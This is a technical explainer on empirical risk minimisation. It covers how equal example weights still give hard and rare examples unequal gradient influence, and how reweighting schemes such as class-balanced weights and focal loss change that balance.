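# Why some examples dominate empirical risk minimisation, and what reweighting them changes

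## Average loss, gradients and example weights

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. It chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts one example. Least-squares regression, maximum-likelihood estimation and the training of most neural networks are special cases. Each example has equal weight in the average, but a handful of badly predicted examples can account for much of the change that training makes to the parameters, while hundreds of others account for very little. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have therefore tried giving examples unequal weights, which they call reweighting, but they disagree about which examples should gain weight and which should lose it.

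### True risk and empirical risk

A training set has n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ. A model with parameters θ has loss ℓᵢ(θ) on example i. Classifiers usually use the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The quantity worth making small is the true risk, the expected loss on a fresh example from the population where the model will operate:

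R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution of that population. ERM puts the empirical risk in its place:

Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

For a single fixed θ, using the average training loss in place of R(θ) is easy to defend. If the training examples are independent draws from the right population, each loss has expectation R(θ), so their average does too, and the average varies less around R(θ) as n grows. For a loss that counts errors, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) bound the gap in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities. With probability at least 1 − η, the gap is at most √(ln(2/η) / (2n)). At 95% confidence, this bound is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 for 10,000.

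Training, however, searches a whole family of candidates for θ rather than fixing it in advance, and in a large enough family some candidate will do well on the sample by luck. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, from the early 1990s, states that ERM approaches the best model in the family as the sample grows if and only if the largest gap between empirical and true risk anywhere in the family shrinks to zero. How fast the gap shrinks depends on how n compares with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. When n is small relative to the VC dimension, even zero training error does not guarantee a small true error. In Vapnik's example, a network for reading handwritten and printed postal digits made 5.1% errors after plain ERM, and the same architecture made 4.1% errors with a training method that also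 limited its capacity.

### The gradient step

Training lowers the empirical risk in small steps. The per-example gradient gᵢ(θ) is the vector of derivatives of ℓᵢ with respect to every parameter. A small move against it lowers that example's loss fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one step of gradient descent with step size α is

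θ ← θ − α · (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(θ)

so the parameters move along the average of the per-example gradients. Most training runs compute this average over a small random batch instead of the whole set. If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, the step is the same in expectation.

The average gradient depends on the directions of the individual gradients as well as their lengths. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter problem in which each example's loss is bowl-shaped, with its minimum between −1 and 1. When the parameter is far to the left of −1, all the gradients have the same sign and every step moves right. Near zero, where the average loss is smallest, about half of the gradients point each way and they cancel. The ERM solution is the point where the gradients average to zero, although most of the individual gradients there are not zero.

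Gradients from different examples can also be nearly at right angles, so that they neither reinforce nor cancel each other. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.018 between the gradients of different text prompts, and 0.003 for image prompts, in the lowest block of Gemma-4, an open language model from Google (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). If one of ten such gradients were ten times as long as each of the others, the average would point close to its direction, with a cosine of 0.96.

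### Weights on examples, and what they cost

Reweighting replaces the factor 1/n by an example weight wᵢ. The weights are non-negative and sum to one:

R(θ; w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(θ)

If the weights are treated as constants in the gradient calculation, each weight multiplies its example's loss and gradient by the same factor. It can change the gradient's length but not its direction. Setting every weight to 1/n gives ERM. Doubling one example's weight relative to the others is equivalent to adding a second copy of it to the training set, and setting its weight to zero removes it. Conventions vary, and *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), for example, represents ERM with a weight of 1 for every example. This rescales the objective without changing its minimiser.

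Unequal weights make the average noisier. Suppose the losses are independent and all have variance σ². Their weighted average then has variance σ² Σᵢ wᵢ², while a plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two agree when

m = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

and this m is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted set is worth. Take ten examples, one with weight 0.5 and nine that share the other half, 1/18 each. The squares sum to 0.25 + 9/324 = 0.278, and the effective sample size is 3.6. With equal weights it would be 10, and with all the weight on one example it would be 1. Much worse cases occur. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, works through an attempt to study the part of a normal distribution beyond five standard deviations by weighting draws. Out of ten million draws, about three have a weight above zero.

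The formula comes from importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution using draws from another. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed its derivation from a 1992 technical report and found so many approximations that they doubt it is a reasonable estimate of the quantity it stands for. The formula uses only the weights, so ten identical copies of one example, equally weighted, count as ten. It is best read as a measure of how concentrated the weights are. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, place it in a family with two other common choices, the exponential of the weights' entropy and the inverse of the largest weight. For the ten weights above, these give 6 and 2, while the usual formula gives 3.6.

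### Three meanings of equal treatment

Papers on reweighting often describe a method as treating examples equally or unequally. This may refer to the weights on the losses, the size of the gradients, or the effect each example has on the final model. These can differ even in a very small problem. If the data are five measurements, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss is ½(θ − y)², then ERM gives the mean, θ = 2.

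| Example | Weight on its loss | Size of its gradient at θ = 2 | Shift in θ if one removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measurement of 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The measurement of 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

ERM guarantees equal weight only for the losses of individual data points, not for groups or regions of the population. A class with 900 examples gets nine times the total weight of a class with 100. Similarly, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that a data point gets weight 1/n whether it represents a large or small share of the population. Correcting the weights within each batch does not fully fix the imbalance between classes. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) notes that common classes appear in almost every batch and rare ones only occasionally, so the rare classes still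 have less influence over the whole run.

Whether examples have **gradients of equal size** depends on the loss function and on how well the model predicts each example. Papers disagree about whether the mean absolute error (MAE), which for a classifier is 1 minus the probability p of the given label, treats examples equally, because they use "equally" in different senses. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, observed that the gradient of the log loss contains a factor 1/p, which is large for badly predicted examples. MAE lacks this factor, so they concluded that it "treats every sample equally". The full title of *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) states that MAE does not treat examples equally. MAE's gradients are largest for examples with middling p. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training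 of Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes MAE's robustness to its smaller gradients on misclassified examples. Both sides' calculations are correct. Zhang and Sabuncu compare the factor that multiplies the gradient of p, while the other two papers compare the whole gradient, including the gradient of p itself, which shrinks as p nears 0 or 1.

**Equal effect on the final model** is harder to determine, because it depends on all the other examples. In the table, the effect is proportional to the gradient only because all five measurements are used to estimate the same parameter. Suppose instead that a model estimates two separate means, one from 90 examples and one from 10. An example that differs from its group's mean by 1 has a gradient of size 1 in either group, but removing it shifts the mean by 1/89 in the large group and by 1/9 in the small one.

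Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the general formula from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Adding a small amount ε to the weight of example i moves the ERM solution by approximately

−ε H⁻¹ gᵢ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H is large in directions where many examples would lose by a change, and its inverse is then small; Koh and Liang speak of the "resistance" of the other training points. For the 500 handwritten digits with the largest predicted influence on one test prediction, the formula closely matched what happened when they removed each digit and retrained a logistic regression.

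This quantity is much less reliable in neural networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes a true minimum with a well-behaved Hessian, that training rarely reaches one, and that the result of removing a single example and retraining varies with the randomness of the run. The paper tested small language models trained with and without chosen grammatical constructions or facts, and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact in question. It also rescaled all gradients to the same length so that outliers with very long gradients would not dominate the scores, which removes part of the inequality between examples that reweighting addresses.

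One can estimate an example's influence without retraining the model by measuring where its update moves the parameters. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each example's update moved Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints, toward its final parameters. For most of the first 70,000 steps, about 0–1% of examples moved the model away from that endpoint. Near the end of the run, at 143,000 steps, 8–10% did. The hardest fifth of the texts supplied about 25% of the normalised contribution in the middle of training, only modestly more than an equal share of 20%.

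Much of the disagreement over reweighting comes from measuring an example's influence in different ways, so claims that seem to conflict can all be true of the same model. People who say that ERM is neutral are referring to the weights on the losses. Those who say that log loss puts too much emphasis on hard examples are referring to gradient size, and those who say that rare classes count for too little are referring to the classes' total effect over a training run.

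### Interpolation and margin

A model interpolates when it fits every training example, so that the training loss approaches zero. Large neural networks can often do this. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its parameters always lowers the log loss further, so the loss has no minimum. More generally, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) notes that a minimum need not exist in ERM, despite the name.

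The margin of an example is how far it lies on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label flips. For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, it is y(θ·x)/‖θ‖. With θ = (3, 4), the point x = (2, 1) has margin 2 if its label is +1 and −2 if its label is −1, because it is then on the wrong side. A classifier that interpolates has a positive margin on every training example, but some of those margins may be tiny.

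An example's effect on the solution also depends on its margin. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, analysed linear models with about as many parameters as examples and found that this effect shrinks, on average, as the example's distance from the boundary grows. The main analysis assumes labels without noise, so examples far from the boundary are mostly ones that the model already gets right. The finding does not carry over to mislabelled examples far on the wrong side, because their loss is high and, by Koh and Liang's formula, high loss raises influence.

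### Four positions on the weights

Some researchers give high-loss and rare examples more weight than ERM does. Others give high-loss examples less weight. For example, *PORT* (2026), a method for training on preference data, assigns smaller weights to examples with noisy labels or large gradients. A third approach computes the weights from a target distribution or from held-out data. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) uses importance weights, which are the ratio of an example's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. Other researchers find that weights hardly change a network once it interpolates its training data. Reweighting could still work if training stops before then, which is consistent with the claim in the title of *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026).

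## Why equal weights produce unequal gradient updates

When every example has weight 1/n, examples contribute unequally to a training step only because their gradients differ. An example's gradient depends on how wrong the model's output is and on how strongly each parameter affects that output. Under log loss, the size of the output error depends almost entirely on the probability the model gives to the correct class.

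### The gradient of the log loss

A classifier with N classes computes N numbers z₁, …, z_N, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the correct class is y, the log loss is

ℓ = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_k is p_k. The term −z_y adds −1 when k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. Therefore

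∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every other class

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). A step against it raises the first logit and lowers the other two, mostly the second.

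Now write p for the probability of the correct class alone. That class contributes (1 − p)² to the squared length of the gradient. The other components are the probabilities of the wrong classes, which sum to 1 − p. Their squares have the smallest sum, (1 − p)²/(N − 1), when the wrong classes share that probability equally, and the largest, (1 − p)², when one wrong class has all of it. So

√(N/(N−1)) · (1 − p) ≤ length of the gradient ≤ √2 · (1 − p)

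*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) proves both bounds for language models, where each class is a token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. In the three-class example, the bounds are 0.98 and 1.13, and the actual length is 1.07. The bounds are equal when there are two classes, and with 50,000 classes the lower bound is almost exactly 1 − p. The spread of probability over the wrong classes therefore changes the length by at most 41%, while 1 − p can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

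The log loss has no upper limit, but the norm of its gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2. When the predicted probability p of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the gradient grows by only about 1%. The size of this gradient therefore differs mainly between examples the model predicts well and those it predicts badly, and hardly at all between bad and extremely bad predictions. The factor 1/p that Zhang and Sabuncu pointed out cancels here because the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p).

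### Squared loss and absolute loss

Other losses distribute the pull differently. For a numerical output f and target y, the squared loss ½(f − y)² has derivative f − y, so the pull is proportional to the error and has no limit. The absolute loss |f − y| has derivative +1 or −1, so the pull is the same however large the error.

| Loss | Size of the pull on the output | A small error | A large error |
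|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, two classes, one logit | 1 − p | 0.01 at p = 0.99 | 0.9 at p = 0.1 |
| Squared loss | Size of the error | 0.1 for an error of 0.1 | 10 for an error of 10 |
| Absolute loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the five measurements from the previous section, four of 0 and one of 10, squared loss gave the mean, 2. With absolute loss, each example's gradient has magnitude 1 when θ is between 0 and 10. Four examples move θ down and one moves it up, so the solution is 0, the median. It would still be 0 if the measurement of 10 were 10,000.

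The constant pull holds for a loss on a numerical output, not for the classifier version of the mean absolute error.

### One per cent of the examples, half of the pull

A two-class model needs only one logit, and the derivative of the log loss with respect to it has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If p is 0.99 on 990 of 1,000 examples and 0.1 on the other 10, the derivative sizes add up to 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 for the 990 and 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 for the 10. So 1% of the examples account for about 48% of the total (9.0 of 18.9), and the derivative for each of them is 90 times as large as for each of the others. Their share of the total loss is even larger, at 70%, because the loss keeps growing as p approaches 0, while the size of the derivative levels off at 1.

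The shares depend on how far training has gone. If the model starts by giving every label probability 0.5, the share of the ten examples rises as the others improve and these ten stay badly predicted.

| p on the 990 | p on the 10 | Total pull of the 990 | Total pull of the 10 | Share of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 48% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 90% |

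The ten examples' share grows between the last two rows because the other gradients shrink, though the ten examples themselves don't change. For a similar reason, small-margin examples can dominate late in training, once the model classifies everything correctly.

### What the rest of the network adds

Training changes parameters, and by the chain rule the gradient on the parameters is the gradient on the logits multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The last layer is the simplest case. It computes the logits as z = Wh, where W is a matrix of parameters and the vector h holds the example's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The gradient for row k of W is

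(p_k − 1) h for the correct class, and p_k h for every other class

so its total length is the length of the output gradient times the length of h. An example with half the output error and features twice as long pulls equally hard on this layer.

In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on every layer it passes back through. Yang and colleagues assume that each layer multiplies the gradient's length by a factor between two positive constants, and they multiply the output bounds by the products of these constants. Over thirty layers, factors between 0.9 and 1.1 could scale the gradient by anything from 0.04 to 17, so the theorem does not rule out a large gradient for a well-predicted example. In measurements during reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues found gradients roughly proportional to 1 − p, but *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that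 high-probability tokens dominate the updates when the training text comes from a sufficiently outdated version of the model.

The features also determine whether examples affect each other. A last-layer step on example A changes the logits of example B in proportion to the inner product of their feature vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, the step does not change B's logits, however large A's gradient is. Examples with similar features rely on the same parameters, so a step on one helps the other if both require the same change and hinders it if they require opposite changes.

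### Why the sum can differ from the sizes

A total of 9.9 against 9.0 counts lengths and ignores directions. If m gradients all have length a, their sum has length m·a when they point the same way, √m·a when they are at right angles to each other, and zero when they cancel in pairs. For the 1,000 examples, with features of length 1, this gives:

| Directions within the group | Length of the sum for the 990 | Length of the sum for the 10 |
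|---|---|---|
| All the same | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| All at right angles | 0.31 | 2.8 |

If the gradients of the 990 well-predicted examples point in the same direction and those of the other ten point in unrelated directions, the 990 small gradients add up to a total of size 9.9, compared with 2.8 for the ten large ones. If instead the ten align and the 990 don't, the totals are 9.0 for the ten and 0.31 for the 990. Each example's loss can be the same in both cases, so the losses alone don't show which group dominates the update.

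Gradients from different groups can also oppose each other. Suppose that the 990 examples have one label and the 10 have the other, and that the model adds a constant, the bias, to every logit. The gradients with respect to the bias sum to 9.9 in one direction for the 990 examples and 9.0 in the other for the ten. The difference of 0.9 favours the majority, so the next update to the bias makes the predictions on the ten slightly worse, even though each of their gradients is 90 times as large as a majority example's.

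*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports this kind of conflict in small trained models that can use a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on most training examples and the wrong answer on the rest. When 90% of the examples fitted the shortcut, the exceptions' gradient was about 9 to 17 times as large as that of the other examples. In one-layer models that kept relying on the shortcut, the two groups' gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions throughout training, with a cosine near −0.9. If these gradient sizes are averages within each group, exactly opposite gradients from groups of 90% and 10% would cancel at a ratio of 9. In one two-layer configuration, the conflict disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, but none of the 30 models learned a rule that generalised.

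*GRAIN* (2026) counts how often gradients cancel, meaning that group gradients have a negative cosine and the overall gradient is close to zero. This happened in 43.2% of the steps of a failed run and 12.4% of the steps of a successful one, with the same model and data but different random starting parameters. The amount of conflict therefore depends on more than the dataset and can't be determined from the examples alone before training. The comparison does not establish whether cancellation caused the failure.

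### Rare classes and the choice of optimiser

Language models have tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Rare tokens each contribute little data, but together they make up a large part of any text.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on random batches, the loss on the rarest tokens hardly fell. Under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the loss fell in every group. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of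 its gradient's size, so parameters with small gradients still move.

To check that class frequency was responsible, Kunstner and colleagues created the same imbalance in images. To MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, which made up half of the enlarged dataset. Gradient descent fitted the original digits easily but made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam learned both. Every gradient was computed on the full dataset, so the result cannot be due to small batches missing rare classes by chance. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, although Kunstner and colleagues point out that this changes the objective.

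They explain the mechanism with a toy problem. Each class k has its own parameter w_k and its own loss ½w_k², and the average loss weights each class by its frequency π_k. A gradient step then gives

w_k ← (1 − α π_k) w_k

The same step size α applies to every class, and the most common class becomes unstable if α is much larger than 1/π₁. At α = 1/π₁, the most common class reaches its minimum in one step, while the error of a class 1,000 times rarer shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 690 steps to halve. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, so the size of each update doesn't depend on π_k. For a simple classifier with log loss, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss of class k after time t falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, and exponentially, at a rate independent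 of π_k, under sign descent. Both results assume continuous training, with infinitely small steps.

Kunstner and colleagues note that gradient descent fits all classes quickly, even when their frequencies are very unequal, if the examples' inputs are nearly orthogonal. Imbalance alone is therefore not enough to slow the fitting of rare classes. They are fit slowly when they share parameters or a step size limit with common classes, and nearly orthogonal inputs remove most of that dependence.

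*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2025) analyses a simple language model that ignores the preceding text and learns one logit per token. Its gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of true frequencies. With 10,000 tokens under Zipf's law, the rarest has a frequency of about 0.00001, and an untrained model gives every token probability 0.0001. In a million tokens of text, the rarest token occurs about ten times. Each occurrence contributes almost 1 towards raising its logit, or about 10 in total, while every other token in the text contributes 0.0001 towards lowering it, or about 100 in total. The many small contributions outweigh the few large ones, which correctly lowers the logit because the model overestimates this token. But averaged over the million tokens, the gradient for this logit has a magnitude of only 0.00009, compared with 0.1 for the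 most common token's logit. The most common token's gradient is therefore over 1,100 times as large, although its log probability needs to move only about three times as far.

In this model, Yadav and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a step size independent of the vocabulary needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of vocabulary size. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it, using squared loss. They also found almost proportional growth for gradient descent, but for sign descent the number of steps grew with the square root of vocabulary size. Sign descent loses this advantage if token frequencies fall off faster than under Zipf's law. Gradient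 descent then needs no more steps for a larger vocabulary, and sign descent scales worse.

Adam does not equalise learning completely. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each parameter matrix as a whole and gives the independent directions in its update equal size. On a task where some facts appeared much more often than others, the two optimisers did equally well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. Both can minimise the same equally weighted average loss, so the choice of optimiser changes how fast different examples affect a model even when each example's weight stays at 1/n.

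Later work has weakened the claim that rare classes explain Adam's overall advantage. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that carefully tuned SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, performs about as well as Adam when batches are small. Class imbalance does not directly explain why batch size matters, since token frequencies are the same at every batch size. In the model of Yadav and colleagues, sign descent had a higher loss than SGD in batches of 64 and 1,024 tokens and a lower one in batches of 32,768. Most of the model's 10,000 tokens are absent from a small batch, and sign descent lowers all their logits by the same amount, whatever their true frequencies, which may partly explain why Adam has little advantage in small batches.

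Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, report counterexamples in which the gap appears without strong imbalance or nearly disappears despite it. On human DNA, whose five symbols occur with nearly equal frequency, SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. They also repeated one of the 2024 experiments, which trained a vision model on an artificially imbalanced version of ImageNet. After they updated the model's design and limited the length of each gradient step, the gap shrank by about 93%. In most of their settings, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and the batch size at which this changed depended on both the data and the network.

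These comparisons concern the overall training loss, and they do not contradict the proofs that gradient descent learns rare classes slowly in simple models. But they show that class frequencies alone are not enough to conclude that a model will learn rare classes slowly. On the imbalanced photographs, where rare classes make up much of the data, SGD with the updated recipe probably learned those classes almost as well as Adam did.

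### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

Small groups can influence training even when their classes are common. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and after each step picked out the images whose loss had changed most. These images often formed pairs of groups that shared a striking feature, such as planes in front of a blue sky and other objects in front of a blue sky. Strengthening the connection from "sky" to "plane" lowers the loss of the first group and raises the loss of the second by a similar amount, so the two groups' gradients are large and nearly opposite.

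Early in training, the network settles where the two groups' gradients nearly cancel, although neither gradient is small. As training continues, the network becomes more sensitive to the sky feature, and steps of the same size begin to overshoot this point. The loss rises on one group and falls on the other, then the reverse, and the swings grow. Because the groups are small, these swings barely affect the average loss at first, but eventually it spikes. The network then either relies less on the sky or moves to a different region of parameter space. At a typical step, the loss rises on about half of all training images.

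Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the selected images into groups by eye and deliberately gave no formal definition of an opposing signal. As evidence that these groups cause the instability, they offer many consistent examples, a toy model and a proof for part of the process in a two-layer linear network. They found similar patterns in text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a new line. They also observed that Adam takes smaller steps than SGD in the directions where the groups conflict, which may contribute to Adam's advantage.

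In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which outliers gain from this kind of training. Gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/α, and networks often train at this limit, called the edge of stability. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 images and followed four groups of 50: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, correctly labelled images shifted far from the other class, and typical images with the wrong label. When the network reached the edge of stability, they continued training one copy with the same step size and another with half that size. Staying at the edge sped up learning on the shifted and mislabelled images and slowed it on the typical and boundary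 images.

Kwag and colleagues then shifted the images by the same distance in random directions instead of a common one. The group's influence on the direction of highest curvature fell about tenfold, and most of its advantage disappeared. To keep that advantage, the outliers had to be unusual and also push the parameters the same way. This matches the difference between m·a and √m·a above.

These results also depended partly on the use of squared loss, under which the gradients of the shifted images persisted even after the network classified them confidently. Under log loss those gradients faded, and only the mislabelled images still benefited from the edge of stability. The experiments used full-batch training on small networks, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so its size in large models is unknown.

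### How ERM can both neglect hard examples and learn most from them

Yang and colleagues write that badly predicted tokens "over-dominate" training, while Kunstner and colleagues show gradient descent making almost no progress on rare tokens and cite work going back to 1993 in which the majority class dominates the gradient. Both descriptions can fit a single training run, because Yang and colleagues compare the gradients of individual tokens, whereas the work on imbalance compares the summed gradients of whole classes and the progress that results. Difficulty is also different from rarity, since a rare class can be easy to recognise and a common class can contain many examples that the model gets wrong.

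When logistic regression with a bias is trained on 990 majority examples and 10 minority examples, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias must be zero at the ERM solution, if one exists. The two classes' total gradients for the bias are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign. The minority supplies half of the total gradient magnitude from 1% of the data, so each of its examples has, on average, 99 times the gradient of a majority example. The size of that gradient is 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so this probability is also 99 times higher, on average, for minority examples. Their larger gradients persist at the solution without changing the model because the majority's gradients cancel them.

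Example weights change this balance. If each minority example has v times the weight of a majority example, the ratio between the two classes' average errors falls from 99 to 99/v. Setting v to 2 lowers the ratio to 49.5, and setting it to 99 makes the average errors equal.

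## The case for giving high-loss and rare examples more weight

If ten of 1,000 examples belong to a rare class, a classifier that always predicts the common class is 99% accurate but wrong about every rare example. Cases like this motivate researchers who want to give rare and high-loss examples more weight. They argue that the many easy examples determine the average, while users encounter a model's errors on unusual or difficult inputs. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) write that ERM weighs all examples equally, "often ignoring the rare and more difficult samples". In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) object to ERM when average performance doesn't reflect the real goal well, such as serving all subgroups of a population fairly.

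This complaint holds even though badly predicted examples have large gradients, because the majority's gradients can cancel them, as in the logistic regression at the end of the previous section. Unequal weights change the parameter values at which the gradients cancel. The methods differ mainly in whether they set an example's weight by the size of its class, the probability the model gives to its label, or its loss.

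### Weights from class size

The oldest method gives each example a weight of N/N_k, where N is the total number of examples and N_k is the number in its class. *Consistent Batch Normalization for Weighted Loss in Imbalanced-Data Environment* (2020) gives the example of a class of one and a class of 99, which each get a total weight of 100. With classes of 990 and 10, each minority example gets 99 times the weight of a majority example, the same ratio that made the average errors equal in the logistic regression. The ten minority examples then have half of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 40.

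Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, report that inverse-frequency weights usually do poorly on large real datasets with many rare classes. Other researchers had already switched to a milder rule, the inverse square root of class frequency, because it worked better. Cui and colleagues argue for milder weights because examples of the same class overlap, so the thousandth photograph of a common bird adds less new information than the tenth.

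Their model supposes that a class contains m distinct prototypes. If the examples so far cover E of them, the next example repeats one of these with probability E/m and otherwise adds a new one. The expected number covered after n examples therefore obeys Eₙ = 1 + βEₙ₋₁ with β = (m − 1)/m, which gives

Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β)

Each class then gets a weight proportional to 1/Eₙ. (Cui and colleagues call Eₙ the effective number of samples, but it measures overlap in the data and is unrelated to the effective sample size 1/Σwᵢ².) With m = 100, ten examples cover 9.6 prototypes and 990 cover practically all 100, so a minority example gets 10.5 times the weight of a majority example. With m = 1,000, it gets 63 times the weight. Weighting by the inverse square root of class size would give it 9.9 times the weight.

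Nobody knows m for each class, so Cui and colleagues use one β for the whole dataset and tune it. Setting β to 0 gives equal weights, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse class frequency. They report gains on datasets with many rare classes. Their test data included iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 classes, the largest with 500 times as many examples as the smallest.

### Focal loss

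A class weight is the same for every example in a class, however well the model predicts it, which is a limitation in object detection. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) considers detectors that classify up to 100,000 candidate locations in each image, only a few of which contain an object. Most of the rest are easy background. Each has a small loss, but there are so many that together they dominate the gradient. Giving background a lower class weight reduces the loss from easy and hard background by the same factor.

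Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

where p is the probability of the correct label. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary log loss, and Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. To find the gradient for a two-class model with one logit, apply the product rule and multiply by the derivative of p with respect to its logit, p(1 − p). Its size is

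(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) + γ p ln(1/p)]

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the log loss. The second appears because the factor also depends on p, so raising p lowers both the factor and the log loss. When p is close to 1, ln(1/p) is close to 1 − p, and the whole expression is close to (1 + γ)(1 − p)^(γ+1). With γ = 2, the gradient of an easy example is roughly proportional to the cube of its error, 1 − p.

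| p | Gradient of the log loss | Gradient of the focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

Lin and colleagues note that at p = 0.9 the focal loss is 100 times smaller than the log loss. The gradient, which determines the parameter updates, is only about 35 times smaller, and for badly predicted examples it is slightly larger than under the log loss.

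In the previous section's example, the ten examples with p = 0.1 supplied 48% of the summed gradient under log loss, and the 990 with p = 0.99 supplied the rest. Under focal loss the ten supply 11.0 and the 990 supply 0.003, so the share of the ten rises to 99.97%. Detection needed a change this large because easy locations can far outnumber hard ones. In an image with 100,000 easy locations and 100 hard ones, with the same probabilities as before, the hard locations supply 8% of the gradient under log loss and 99.7% under focal loss.

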